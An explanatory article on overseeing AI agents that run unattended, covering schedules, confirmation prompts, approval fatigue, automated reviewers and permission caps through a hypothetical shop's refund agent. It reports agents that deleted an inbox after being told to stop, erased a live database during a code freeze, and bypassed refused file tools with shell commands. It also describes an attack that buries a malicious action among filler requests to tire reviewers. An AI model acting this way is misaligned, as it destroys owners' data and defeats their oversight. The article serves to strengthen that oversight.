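# Supervising unattended AI agents through digests and alerts

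## What it means to supervise an agent while absent

An AI agent is a program in which a language model (software that produces text in response to text) works through a task by choosing actions that other software then carries out. When OpenAI first let users schedule work for ChatGPT, Fortune (2025) described agents as programs that can perform assignments for a user autonomously. Many agents work in front of the person who assigned the task, who can watch and step in. An *unattended agent* works while no person is watching or available to answer it, often at night. Its owner is still responsible for the results but cannot approve the steps. The owner therefore supervises it through limits set beforehand, a summary read afterwards, and messages that interrupt the owner for the few things that cannot wait.

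The model can access a mailbox or a payment system only through the surrounding software. It produces a request in a fixed format, for instance to fetch a certain email, and the software executes the request and adds the result to the text that the model receives next. A request and its result together make up a tool call. The cycle repeats until the model produces a closing message instead of a request, or until the software stops it. A *run* is one execution of the agent, from the trigger that starts it to its end, and it may contain a few tool calls or hundreds.

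A hypothetical small online shop has an agent that starts at 02:00 every night, reads the support mailbox, looks up the orders that customers write about, drafts replies and issues small refunds. It makes about 40 tool calls on a typical night. It may issue up to 20 refunds a night of up to 50 euros each, so it can refund at most 1,000 euros a night. Replies stay in the drafts folder until the owner sends them. The owner receives a summary at 07:30. The shop has only one owner, who sleeps at night and takes holidays. If nobody checks on the agent for two weeks, it can refund up to 14,000 euros.

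### What starts a run

An unattended agent usually starts on a schedule. Cloudflare's *Schedule tasks*, a manual page for developers building agents on the company's servers, lists four ways to set one: a delay in seconds, a fixed date, a repeating interval, and a cron expression. Cron is the traditional Unix scheduler. Its expressions have five fields, for minute, hour, day of the month, month and weekday, with an asterisk meaning "every". The shop's schedule would be `0 2 * * *`, or 2 a.m. every day. The scheduler keeps the entry in a database so it survives a restart, and an alarm wakes the agent at the scheduled time.

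Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, reads a cron expression without a time zone as Coordinated Universal Time. For a shop in Berlin, the line above would start a run at 03:00 in winter and 04:00 in summer. Anthropic also warns that a run scheduled exactly on the hour can start several minutes late.

Events such as a new email, a message in a team's chat, a proposed code change or a web request from another program can also start runs. The shop could run its agent for each customer email instead of having it check the mailbox once a night. The number of runs would then depend on how many people write in, which is one reason vendors set limits. OpenAI's help page *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* gives a maximum of 30 event-triggered runs an hour and 720 a day across all of a user's tasks.

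Whatever the trigger, the model works from an instruction that somebody wrote earlier. Each run of a Claude Code scheduled task normally opens a new session, so Anthropic advises making the instruction self-contained and spelling out what success looks like. Anthropic also treats the stored instruction as the agent's assignment but not as consent to any particular action during the run, when nobody is present to give that consent.

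### How a scheduled agent differs from a scheduled query

Companies ran programs overnight long before language models existed. Snowflake, a data-warehouse company, sells both scheduled database queries and agent automations, and explains the difference in its guide to the agent feature. A scheduled query runs the same code each time and returns a result in the same form. If it breaks, the database marks it as failed and provides an identifier to look up. Snowflake describes an agent automation as "a saved prompt on a schedule". With a free-form prompt, the model works out a new approach on every run, so the form of the output drifts and the results may differ.

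A nightly query that counted the shop's refunds from the previous day would return a number or an error. The agent, by contrast, has to decide whether "the mug arrived in two pieces, not impressed" is a refund request, whether to refund the mug or the whole order, and whether the same customer already wrote on Sunday. It can get any of these wrong while every tool call works. If it refunds the wrong order, the payment system still accepts the refund and the software marks the run as complete. A run can also end normally without the agent having done the work.

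Queries can also mislead. If a table stops updating on Tuesday, a query that reads it will return stale answers that look normal for the rest of the week. But an owner who has read the query's code knows what it will do every night, and can't predict an agent's behavior nearly as well from its prompt. An agent therefore needs continuing supervision, while a query mostly needs testing and an error message.

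An agent can also stay silent because it has judged that nothing is worth reporting. For Android Authority's *I automated my day with ChatGPT Scheduled Tasks*, published in mid-2026, a reporter had ChatGPT watch a software project for critical security updates. The first notification came on the fifth day, about a major patch. The reporter assumed there had been no new code before then, but when asked, ChatGPT said that minor patches had come in and had not warranted a notification. That may well have been the right choice, but a script that compared version numbers would have followed a rule the reporter could look up.

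### Four products of 2026

Running an agent unattended once took some engineering, but in 2026 it became a built-in app feature. OpenAI launched automations for Codex, its programming agent, on 2 February with a desktop app for macOS. A user writes instructions and a schedule, Codex works in the background, and the results go into a queue for review. OpenAI's *Introducing the Codex app* does not label automations as a beta or preview. The app came to Windows on 4 March and, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, became part of a new ChatGPT desktop app on 9 July.

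Anthropic followed on 14 April with what it then called routines. A sample instruction in Anthropic's *Introducing routines in Claude Code* (2026) begins "Every night at 2am" and tells the agent to take the top bug from a list, attempt a fix and open a draft pull request, a proposed code change that waits for a person to accept it. The agent runs on Anthropic's servers, so the owner's laptop can stay closed. Anthropic has since renamed the feature scheduled tasks, and in November 2026 still classed it as a research preview whose behaviour and limits may change.

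ChatGPT's scheduled tasks, which began in a simpler form in January 2025, reach a much wider public. OpenAI began rolling out an overhauled version to paying users on 17 June 2026. On 25 August it added runs triggered by Gmail, Slack or GitHub events and opened basic scheduling to free accounts. By late November the feature was available on plans from Free to Enterprise, with event triggers only on the more expensive ones. OpenAI also began gradually releasing "dots", always-on agents that keep working on a goal between conversations, at the end of September.

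The most recent of the four comes from GitLab, a platform where companies store and build software. GitLab (2026) announced scheduled automations on 19 November as a beta feature of version 19.6. They can run at intervals from 15 minutes to three months according to the announcement, or up to one month according to GitLab's fuller description. One suggested use is a Friday summary of the week's finished work for colleagues outside engineering. Two of the four products were still labelled preview or beta in November 2026, so their details may change.

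### Before, during and after the run

An owner can control an agent at three moments. The first is before the run, when the owner sets limits. The owner of a Claude Code task selects the code repositories, network access and connectors (links to services such as a mailbox) that the task can use. Anthropic includes all of the owner's connectors by default, so the owner has to remove any that the task shouldn't use. OpenAI's *Automations*, part of the developer documentation for Codex, describes a sandbox (a fenced-off working area) with settings that range from read-only to full access. Before the run, the owner also sets ceilings, such as the shop's 50 euros and 20 refunds, and decides which actions the agent should prepare but not complete. These *staged actions*, such as a draft email or an unmerged code change, are ready but have not yet taken effect.

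During the run, control means approval or interruption. A *confirmation prompt* halts the agent until a person allows or refuses one action. OpenAI pauses a scheduled task at such a prompt until the user has reviewed it, so a prompt at 02:10 waits until morning at the earliest. Even someone at the screen can develop *approval fatigue*, the tendency to approve prompts without reading them after seeing many harmless ones. An *automated reviewer* is a separate model that allows or blocks the agent's proposed actions in place of a person. Claude Code uses one by default for most scheduled runs on Anthropic's servers. An *alert* is a message that should interrupt a person before the next regular summary.

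After a run, the owner may have two accounts of it to review. The *run record* is the log of the agent's actions, written by the surrounding software. The *self-report* is the agent's own written account. A refund appears in the run record because the software sent a request to the payment system, but the model can write "I refunded three customers" in its self-report whether or not that matches the record. A *digest* is a periodic summary of one or more runs for later reading, and it can draw on either account. The *review interval* is the time between one human review of the agent's work and the next.

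A record is most useful when it separates the agent's actions from the owner's, and products differ on this. Anthropic notes that anything a Claude Code task does through its owner's connected accounts appears under the owner's name. GitLab gives each automation its own account, so the audit log distinguishes agents from people.

Reviewing an agent's work after a run can repair mistakes but can't prevent them. The owner can delete a bad draft at breakfast with no harm done, but the shop has to ask a customer for the money back to recover a mistaken refund. The harder an action is to undo, the more of its supervision has to happen before or during the run.

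All of this assumes that the agent ran. To detect when it did not, engineers borrow tools from server monitoring. A *heartbeat* is a signal sent at expected times to show that the agent is still working. A *dead man's switch*, named after the handle that stops a train when the driver lets go, is an alarm that goes off when an expected signal fails to arrive. The *grace period* is the extra time allowed after a signal is due, so that a run starting a few minutes late does not set off the alarm. OpenAI uses "heartbeat-style" differently, for recurring wake-up calls sent to the agent rather than from it.

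### One night at the shop

At 02:00 on a Tuesday the scheduler starts the run. The agent lists the mailbox, finds 13 new messages and reads them one by one. It looks up ten orders, writes 12 drafts, issues three refunds of 18, 35 and 50 euros, and saves a summary of its work. The run takes 40 tool calls in total.

One customer asks for a 120-euro refund. The payment tool rejects anything above 50 euros, so the agent drafts a holding reply and leaves the decision to the owner. If the owner had set a confirmation prompt instead of a fixed limit, the run would have stopped there, and the remaining customers would have gone unanswered until somebody woke up. An automated reviewer might have let the run continue, or it might have blocked the 35-euro refund because the same order had already received a refund on Sunday.

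The thirteenth message has no draft reply. In it, a customer writes that a lamp from the shop overheated and scorched a table. Other customers own the same lamp. The agent can put this in the digest, where the owner will see it five hours later, or send an alert that rings the owner's phone at night. If it also rings the phone for every angry customer, the owner will soon switch it off.

The run ends at 02:20 and the software sends a heartbeat. Without it, a supervisor who finds no drafts or refunds in the morning might not be able to tell whether the agent crashed at 02:01 or no customers wrote that night.

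The digest arrives at 07:30 and lists 13 messages, 12 drafts, three refunds totalling 103 euros, one decision about 120 euros, and one complaint about a lamp. If the model wrote the digest, it is a self-report, and the owner can check it most quickly by comparing the refunds with the run record. The owner has a few minutes before the shop opens, so the decision and the complaint have to stand out from the 11 routine replies.

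On Saturday the owner leaves for two weeks in the mountains. The digests keep arriving, the drafts pile up unsent, and every night at 02:00 the agent starts again with permission to refund another 1,000 euros.

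## What happens to a confirmation prompt when nobody answers

Suppose the shop's owner has replaced the fixed refund limit with a confirmation prompt for refunds above 50 euros. At 02:10 the agent requests the 120-euro refund and the software asks for permission, but the owner is asleep. The software can keep waiting, or it can stop waiting after a while and either refuse the refund or issue it. It can also queue the request and let the agent get on with other work.

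None of this happens unless the surrounding software enforces the prompt by holding back the tool call. A model may fail to follow an instruction to ask for confirmation. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) recounts how a safety researcher told an open-source agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to.

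### The run waits

While the software waits for an answer, the agent takes no unapproved action, but all its other work stops too. If the prompt appears at the fourth of 13 messages, nine customers have no draft reply in the morning. When the owner approves, the agent resumes with what it read at 02:10, although the customer may have written again since.

In Claude Code, the next night's scheduled run can start in a new session while the old one is still halted. At the shop, the new run would find the same unanswered messages and could stop at the same 120-euro refund. If the owner came back and approved both prompts, they would pay the customer twice, unless the payment system caught the duplicate.

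According to Anthropic's *Schedule recurring tasks in Claude Code Desktop*, a Claude Code task running on the user's own computer in "Ask" mode stalls when it needs a tool it has no permission for, and its session stays open in the sidebar until the user answers. Anthropic at first told users to expect no approval prompts during runs on Anthropic's servers. Its current documentation lists cases in which a cloud run halts until someone opens it and answers, even with the automated reviewer. One is when an action matches an "ask" rule, which always requires a person. Another is when the reviewer has blocked three actions in a row, or 20 in total, and the software goes back to asking the user.

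A user of Antigravity, Google's programming agent, reported the same problem on Google's developer forum. In *Scheduled Tasks waiting on approvals... in the middle of the night!*, jld complained of waking up to find that a scheduled task had been waiting for approval to use external tools. The user could find no way to approve all such tools in advance and asked what scheduled tasks were for. This single complaint shows that the problem exists but not how common it is.

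### The prompt expires and the software refuses

Claude Code's non-interactive mode, which developers use to start the agent from a script, doesn't wait for an answer because it has no screen on which to ask. It refuses any tool call that needs approval unless a rule or the developer's own code has already approved it. The `dontAsk` setting does the same in other sessions, though it has no effect in cloud sessions. It also blocks the tool the agent uses to ask the user questions, so an agent that can't tell which of two orders a customer means has to guess or leave the message alone.

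A product could also wait ten minutes before refusing, but that makes no difference to an owner who sleeps until seven.

Refusal is the usual safe default because it leaves things as they were. Claude Code also denies an action if the server running its automated reviewer returns no verdict. Refusing works well for a single, self-contained action but causes problems when a task takes several actions and the refusal falls between them.

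Suppose the agent refunds 35 euros through the payment system and then has to mark the order as refunded in the shop's own records. If the software refuses the second call, the money is gone but the order doesn't show the refund, so the next night's agent may issue another.

Refusal is therefore safe only if the agent can stop cleanly halfway. The shop could have the agent mark the order "refund in progress" before it pays, so an interrupted refund is visible, and have the payment system reject a second refund for the same order number. It could also put the step that might need approval before the agent changes anything. These are ordinary precautions against crashes, and an unanswered prompt has much the same effect as a crash.

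A second difficulty is that, after a refusal, the agent may look for another route to the same result. Anthropic notes that in a non-interactive run, the refused action does not happen and Claude keeps working, even after the number of refusals that would bring back prompts in an interactive session. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) studied 290 public reports of programming agents misusing their access to files. In 77 of them, part of the cause was that rules on the agent's built-in file tools did not apply to shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system. An agent that could not read a file with the built-in tool could print it with a shell command.

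Unlike a person who refuses an action, an expired prompt can't provide a reason, so the agent can't tell whether the owner objected to this refund, to refunds in general, or to nothing at all. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about permission decisions and then surveyed 115. They recommend that permission systems distinguish rejecting a single action from rejecting a whole approach. An unattended agent needs instructions that make this distinction in advance, such as an instruction to leave a customer's case for the owner once the software has refused a refund.

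Refusals can also go unnoticed. In the run history of a Claude Code cloud task, Anthropic marks a run as successful if the session ended without a reported failure. Work that the agent could not complete appears only in the transcript. An owner who checks only the status could miss that the same refund was refused every night for a week.

### The prompt expires and the action goes ahead

The opposite rule treats silence as consent. This can be reasonable when the owner is awake, since it works like the short delay some email programs offer before sending a message. But an owner who is asleep at 02:10 can't use the delay to stop the refund, so the agent sends the 120 euros at 02:20, and a fraudster who wrote the request only has to wait ten minutes.

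Claude Code's `bypassPermissions` mode is close to a prompt that approves itself after a delay, but it doesn't wait. It disables prompts and safety checks so that tool calls run immediately, except for a short list of actions that still trigger a prompt or a refusal. A prompt that approves itself is worse in one respect, because it looks like a safeguard in the settings, while an owner who chooses `bypassPermissions` knows that nobody is checking.

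Doing nothing is sometimes riskier than acting. If a customer reports that a lamp overheated, taking the lamp off sale overnight loses the shop a few orders at most, and the owner can put it back in the morning. But an owner who would let the agent treat silence as a yes in this case can give it permission in advance, so it doesn't need to ask.

### The action goes into a queue

With a queue, the software sets the 120-euro refund aside, tells the agent that the refund is pending, and lets the agent continue with the other customers. The shop's drafts folder already works this way. Claude Code has a limited version of this queue. Actions that its automated reviewer blocks appear under a "Recently blocked" tab, where the user can approve one so that the agent may retry it.

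Zhong and colleagues built a more thorough version for files, called YoloFS, which holds back every change an agent makes. The agent sees its changes as if they were real, but the original files stay untouched until the user reviews and commits the result. The agent cannot commit its own work. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99% of the time, the same as without the system, and needed the user less. On 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, the agents noticed and undid the damage in eight. In the other three, the harmful changes were still held back, so the user could reject them.

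Queuing actions for approval has limits. Staging doesn't work for reading a password, because the agent can't unread it, so YoloFS asks before such accesses. An action that depends on a queued one also has to wait. For example, the agent can't tell a customer that the money is on its way while the refund is pending. Queued requests go out of date, so before the software carries out a refund that the agent proposed five hours earlier, it should check that the order hasn't already been refunded.

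Of the four options, a queue is best for the shop because it delays one customer by a few hours and doesn't affect the others. But it depends on the owner reading the queue with some care.

### How often a run would stall

Products that wait may seem tolerable if prompts are rare. Assume that the agent makes 40 tool calls a night and that each call has an independent 2% chance of needing approval. A given call goes through unhindered with probability 0.98, and all 40 do so with probability 0.98 multiplied by itself 40 times. The chance of at least one prompt is

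1 − 0.98^40 ≈ 1 − 0.446 ≈ 0.55

The run stalls on about 55% of nights, or nearly eight of the owner's 14 nights in the mountains. When it stalls, the first prompt comes on average at about the 18th call, which leaves more than half of the night's work undone. Even if someone answers that prompt, the run will stop again at a later call on roughly a third of the stalled nights.

Longer runs stall much more often. With the same 2% chance per call, a 200-call run stalls on about 98% of nights. For a 40-call run to stall on no more than one night in 20, the chance per call would have to fall to about 0.13%, or one call in 780.

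The 2% figure and the independence are both assumptions. In practice, prompts tend to come in groups because similar actions match the same rule. The shop averages 0.8 prompts a night. If they always arrived four at a time, work would stall on only one night in five, but the owner would have four decisions to make after each of those nights. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the automated reviewer blocked at least one action in about 10% of sessions at the payroll company Gusto. Most of those sessions probably carried on, since a single block does not halt Claude Code. If each block had instead been a prompt to someone asleep, all of those sessions would have stalled.

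### How stalls lead owners to switch prompts off

An owner whose runs keep halting will want to stop the prompts. For tasks on the user's computer, Anthropic recommends starting the task once by hand and selecting "always allow" at each prompt. Later runs can then use those tools without a prompt. This prevents stalls, but a person who watched the agent refund one broken mug may have approved the refund tool for every later run. The owner can review and revoke these approvals on the task's page, but may forget that they exist.

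People who sit at the screen switch prompts off too. Anthropic reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that pre-approved some shell commands. Five percent allowed any shell command. Another 43% allowed all programs in a language such as Python, which can do nearly anything a shell command can. About 62% had at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions began with prompts bypassed.

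These programmers lose only seconds to each prompt. An owner who loses a night's work when an agent stops to ask has a stronger motive to avoid prompts, though Anthropic has not published separate figures for scheduled runs.

People can still supervise an agent after switching its prompts off. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users enabled automatic approval more often than other users and also interrupted the agent more often. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and intervening when needed. This kind of supervision isn't possible when the agent runs overnight with nobody watching.

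Zhong and colleagues collected 290 reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, about 13 agent products. They classed 158 as confirmed harm, 49 as demonstrated attacks, and 83 as weaknesses without demonstrated harm. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of the reports. In 80 of these the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt gave the user too little information to judge the action, with some reports in both groups. One user of the programming tool Cursor turned off delete protection so that the agent could clear out duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

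Among the cases where the researchers could tell whether the user had recovered from the damage, 40% were wholly or partly unrecoverable. Another 29% took substantial effort to repair, such as restoring from backups.

The study doesn't establish how much riskier it is to run without prompts, because most of the reports come from public issue trackers, where people write about failures and not uneventful sessions, and nobody knows how many sessions ran with automatic approval. It does explain why leaving prompts on doesn't guarantee safety. A prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks like routine installation, but approving it authorises whatever code the file contains. Zhong and colleagues concluded that users who met many such prompts ended up always allowing them.

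In responses to a US government consultation on agent security, Perplexity and Anthropic identified approval fatigue as a core vulnerability, and Microsoft argued for sending only higher-impact or uncertain actions to a person.

### Answering from a phone or over breakfast

Sending each prompt to the owner's phone might get an answer within minutes. But at 0.8 prompts a night, the owner would expect about 11 during a two-week holiday, most of them between 2:00 and 2:30 a.m. To answer one like "Refund 120 euros?", the owner would also need to see the customer's message and the order. Alternatively, the system could hold all the prompts until morning, when the owner could answer them together, after some sleep and with the context at hand.

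Either way, the repair works only if people notice the bad request when they see it. A high approval rate doesn't show whether they do. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic, but most of those prompts are probably for safe, routine commands that a careful reader would approve too. Software also shouldn't treat a long series of approvals as a firm preference. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue instead. To find out whether people are reading the prompts, someone has to insert a request that they ought to refuse.

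Anthropic tested whether people would approve dangerous commands in permission prompts. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for what they knew as a coding study, in which they used Claude Code in a test environment. They knew the vendor was evaluating them but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approval did no harm because only the displayed text had changed. Anthropic also ran the same commands past its automated reviewer.

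The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the automated reviewer stopped 937 (89%). The reviewer blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved. The testers caught six that the reviewer let through, so having a person check after the reviewer would have raised the total from 937 to 943. The remaining 110 commands got past both.

People also became less likely to block dangerous commands as a session went on. They blocked about 17% early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated reviewer's rate stayed flat.

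The drop fits approval fatigue, but the testers' early performance matters more for an owner who wants to answer prompts at breakfast. Even early in the session, they let through five of every six dangerous commands, and fatigue can't explain most of that. They may not have understood the commands, or may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do damage. Whatever the reason, being rested and having only a short batch to review would not have fixed the problem by itself.

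The experiment has serious limits. Anthropic was testing its own product and published the result in the announcement that made that product the default. The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose if a command wiped it, whereas the shop's owner would be giving away the shop's money. The inserted commands were clearly dangerous, so the 89% may not hold for a subtle error such as a refund for the wrong order. The comparison also leaves out how often the reviewer, or a person, would have blocked a harmless command.

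Anthropic also reports a comparison from real use, where people had something at stake. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated reviewer. The difference is in the same direction as the earlier result, but users had chosen their own mode and may have used the two for different work, and a model graded the harm.

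Human judgement looks better in Yan's independent experiment, where 113 participants without a software background supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, such as sending messages, spending money and deleting things. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved each action separately, a second relied on an automated reviewer, and a third wrote standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of consequence.

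Approving each action separately blocked 20.1 percentage points more of the overreach than the standing rules did (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The automated reviewer blocked 14.5 points more than the rules. The rules group let through 148 of what must have been 245 unwanted actions. This implies that they stopped about 40% and that people who judged every action stopped roughly 60%. The 60% rate is far above the 13.6% in Anthropic's test and no worse than the rate for Yan's automated reviewer.

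Several differences could account for the gap. Yan's participants judged everyday actions described in plain language, not shell commands. They saw 18 requests, while a long programming session can produce well over 50. More than a third of the requests were wrong, which gave participants reason to stay alert, while Anthropic's testers saw one bad command in a whole session. A real shop's prompts would be worded like Yan's, but something would rarely be wrong, as in Anthropic's test.

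Yan's results suggest that the number of prompts doesn't fully explain why people approve overreach. People with standing rules saw fewer prompts, 10.9 on average instead of 18, yet they approved more of the overreach. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went through, 133 did so because a participant saw the prompt and approved it.

Batching also has the drawback of putting every decision at the end. Salerno and colleagues cite a study in which 48 participants preferred confirming at points during a task to confirming once when it was done. An early correction can save the rest of the work, but the shop's owner can only give one before going to bed.

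People respond differently to plans than to requests for single actions. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval before it starts, against 3% of requests for single actions. The two rates don't measure the same thing, because rejecting a plan is a normal part of working on it, since the software offers to keep planning and the user types what to change. A rejected plan may be safe but not what the user wanted. Still, the contrast suggests that people engage with a proposal they can compare with their own intentions, such as "Refund broken items below 50 euros and leave everything else for me." The owner can read that proposal in the evening, before anyone knows which customers will write.

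### A model in which more oversight is less safe

If a reviewer's attention is limited, each unnecessary prompt leaves less of it for a dangerous one. Turan (2026) simulates this in *Oversight Has a Capacity*. A program gives each proposed action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions below a threshold run automatically, and the rest go to a human reviewer. Lowering the threshold sends more actions to the reviewer, which is what "more oversight" usually means.

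The simulated reviewer tires. After ℓ reviews, the probability of judging the next dangerous action correctly is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

where C is the number of reviews the person can do before fatigue sets in. With C at 25, the first 25 reviews are perfect. After 35 the probability is 0.8. After 65 it reaches the floor of 0.2 and stays there, so that four of every five dangerous actions get a yes.

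Dangerous actions can get through whether the threshold is high or low. The program runs them without asking if it is high, and if it is low, the reviewer has already reviewed many harmless actions by the time a dangerous one arrives. Turan ran the simulation on 125 programming actions, 83 of which needed approval or should never have run, to find what share sent to the reviewer would let the least danger through.

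| Reviews before fatigue (C) | Best share to send to the reviewer | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In every row, asking about everything was worse than asking about roughly two thirds. An attacker could exploit the same weakness by hiding one malicious action among many routine ones. With C at 25 and a program that sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, the malicious action got through 40% of the time after 50 filler actions. When the program sent only 26%, the attack failed until there were about 100 filler actions. At the shop, the filler could be 50 trivial emails that each ask for a small exception.

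Turan's result comes from a model, not a study of people. Turan states that it follows from the assumption that reviewers tire, and that nobody has fitted the fatigue curve to real reviewers. The set of actions is small and deliberately difficult, and one person labelled it. The best shares in the table therefore don't show how many prompts a real owner should receive. The assumption that a fresh reviewer makes no mistakes looks especially generous compared with the 17% that Anthropic's testers managed early on.

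The model helps separate two problems, reviewer fatigue and stalled runs. The shop's 0.8 prompts a night are too few to tire a reviewer who can handle even ten, but enough to stall the run on most nights. An agent with hundreds of prompts has both problems. Reducing the number of prompts eases fatigue, but even a rare prompt will stop everything behind it unless the request is queued or cleanly refused.

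### The prompts worth keeping

An owner still has reason to keep prompts for actions that nobody can undo, where one more imperfect check may be worth a few hours' delay. The automated reviewer in Anthropic's experiment missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. The practitioners whom Salerno and colleagues studied made a similar distinction: they were generally comfortable with limited, low-risk access and much less comfortable with sensitive data, destructive actions, or anything outside the task.

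However, the dangerous command in Anthropic's experiment was also a rare, high-stakes prompt, and most people approved it. It appeared among routine requests in the same format. If the software never asks about routine actions, prompts may get more attention because they are unusual. This is plausible, but neither Anthropic nor Yan tested it directly.

The content of a prompt can make it more likely to get an answer. Salerno and colleagues recommend making an action's consequences clearer, including whether anyone can reverse it. The shop owner could judge the refund itself instead of a tool call if the prompt showed the customer's message, the order, the amount and any earlier refund on the same order, with a note that the money will be hard to recover.

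The shop might need one such prompt every two weeks. The 120-euro refund can go into a queue while the agent answers everyone else, and the customer waits five hours, mostly while asleep. If the request goes unanswered for several days, it should expire and count as a refusal. It should also appear in the next digest as an open case, so that the owner doesn't return and approve a refund that the customer's bank has already paid.

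## Limits and automated checks set before the run

With a confirmation prompt, a person decides on one action when the agent proposes it. The shop's 50-euro limit covers every refund in advance, and the owner can set it in the afternoon, but it can't take account of the circumstances of a customer who writes that night. Warp's *How to run unattended agents*, a guide from a company that hosts agents, lists what to settle before the first run: what starts it, what material the agent needs, where it runs, what it may read and write, what it should produce, and where a person will check the result.

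The owner can turn some of these decisions into fixed permissions. Others need judgement overnight, which a second model can supply, and some can wait in a staging area until morning. A few actions can go ahead because the owner can reverse them later.

### Permissions and caps

The surest way to block an action in advance is to remove the tools the agent would need to take it. Before each scheduled run, DualEntry's accounting software removes every tool that would write or send anything through an outside service. The agent also can't approve a record or reclassify entries in bulk during the run, even if its owner has permission to do both. The agent will email a report if its owner types an instruction to do so, but when the same instruction runs on a schedule, it only produces the report.

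The shop's agent must do more than write reports, so the owner has to decide tool by tool what to give it. The agent needs to read the mailbox, look up orders, save drafts and issue refunds, but not to delete messages or change prices. The owner should also check what each credential (the password or key behind a tool) permits, because a key that allows saving drafts may also allow sending them.

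GitHub's agentic workflows run agents on a code repository on a schedule or in response to events. *Under the hood* (2026) describes an agent in these workflows that holds no credentials. Separate programs keep the credentials and pass the agent's requests along, so the agent has none to leak.

Network access can be just as narrow. OpenAI (2026) runs Codex inside the company with lists of permitted and blocked destinations, and asks a person about any unfamiliar address. Nobody can answer at 02:10, so an unattended agent should treat an unfamiliar address as blocked. The shop's agent needs to reach only the mail server, the order database and the payment provider.

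Caps limit how much of a permitted thing the agent can do. By default, GitHub stops a workflow's run when it has used $10 of model time, and skips further runs once the workflow has used $50 in 24 hours. These limits protect the owner from a large bill for the agent's own work, but they don't limit what the agent gives away. The shop needs a cap in the payment tool for that, and the tool has to keep its own count because the agent starts afresh each night.

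The shop's cap of 1,000 euros a night is probably too high. The agent refunded 103 euros on the Tuesday described earlier. A cap of 200 euros a night would limit refunds over two unsupervised weeks to 2,800 euros instead of 14,000. The lower cap would occasionally delay a refund. If a bad batch of mugs led to five refund requests of 45 euros in one night, the fifth customer would have to wait for the owner.

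Like prompts, these limits only work if software enforces them. *Authorization you build*, a set of UT Austin lecture slides, describes a July 2025 incident on the programming platform Replit. An agent erased a live database with records on about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies, even though the user had repeatedly ordered a code freeze. The freeze existed only in the conversation, and the agent had working credentials for the database.

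Anthropic's *Permission modes*, part of the Claude Code documentation, describes a milder form of the same weakness. If a user writes "don't push", the automated reviewer blocks matching actions. But it finds that instruction by rereading the conversation each time, and in a long session the software may condense the conversation and lose the instruction. For a hard guarantee, Anthropic recommends a deny rule, which blocks the action in every mode.

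### What the automated reviewer decides

A permission that allows a 35-euro refund allows it whether or not the refund is deserved. An automated reviewer considers each action separately. Claude Code first checks an action against the owner's fixed rules, which settle most of the cases they cover. Of the remaining actions, it allows those that only read and most edits to files in the working folder, and sends nearly all the others to the reviewer.

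The reviewer receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of the tool calls. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that an agent could use its explanations to argue for a bad action, and that tool results could contain hostile text from an email or web page. Leaving both out also improved the reviewer's performance on a test set of actions that exceeded the user's request.

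This design leaves a gap for the shop, because the reviewer would see a request to refund 35 euros on a certain order but neither the customer's email nor the order's history. It couldn't tell whether the mug had broken or whether the shop had already refunded the order on Sunday. Claude Code lets the owner's software attach a note for the reviewer to a tool's result, so the shop could use one to tell the reviewer about the earlier refund. A payment system that rejects second refunds, as suggested earlier, would make the note unnecessary.

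The reviewer checks an action in up to two passes. The first pass gives only a yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags the action, a second pass works through the block rules, their exceptions, and what the user authorised, with written reasoning. The reviewer can block an action even if it would help with the task. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of development in a code repository, and the agent tried to delete a whole group of them from the shared server. The current reviewer would block this because the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. An owner who wants a routine action to pass every night can add an exception to the reviewer's settings.

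After a block, the agent receives the reason, usually the name of the rule, and an instruction to look for a safer way without working around the refusal. A wrong block therefore costs one action and not the rest of the night. In Anthropic's test on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, the reviewer blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. If all 40 of the shop's nightly calls went to the reviewer and the same rate held, the chance of at least one wrong block would be

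1 − 0.996^40 ≈ 0.15

That is about one night in seven, compared with stalls on 55% of nights under the earlier assumptions for prompts. Anthropic's figure comes from programming work, though, and might not apply to refunds.

The reviewer also lets some harmful actions through. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. The sample is small, and Anthropic has since moved the reviewer to a newer model. Anthropic calls the reviewer a substantial improvement on having no checks, but arguably worse than carefully approving every action by hand. Few people may be that careful, since Anthropic's paid testers did much worse than the reviewer. At 02:10 nobody is there to approve actions anyway, so the shop's alternative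 to the reviewer is to refuse them outright.

### When the reviewer hands back to a person

Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval after its automated reviewer blocks three actions in a row or 20 in one session. Approving the prompted action resumes automated review. Users can't change either limit.

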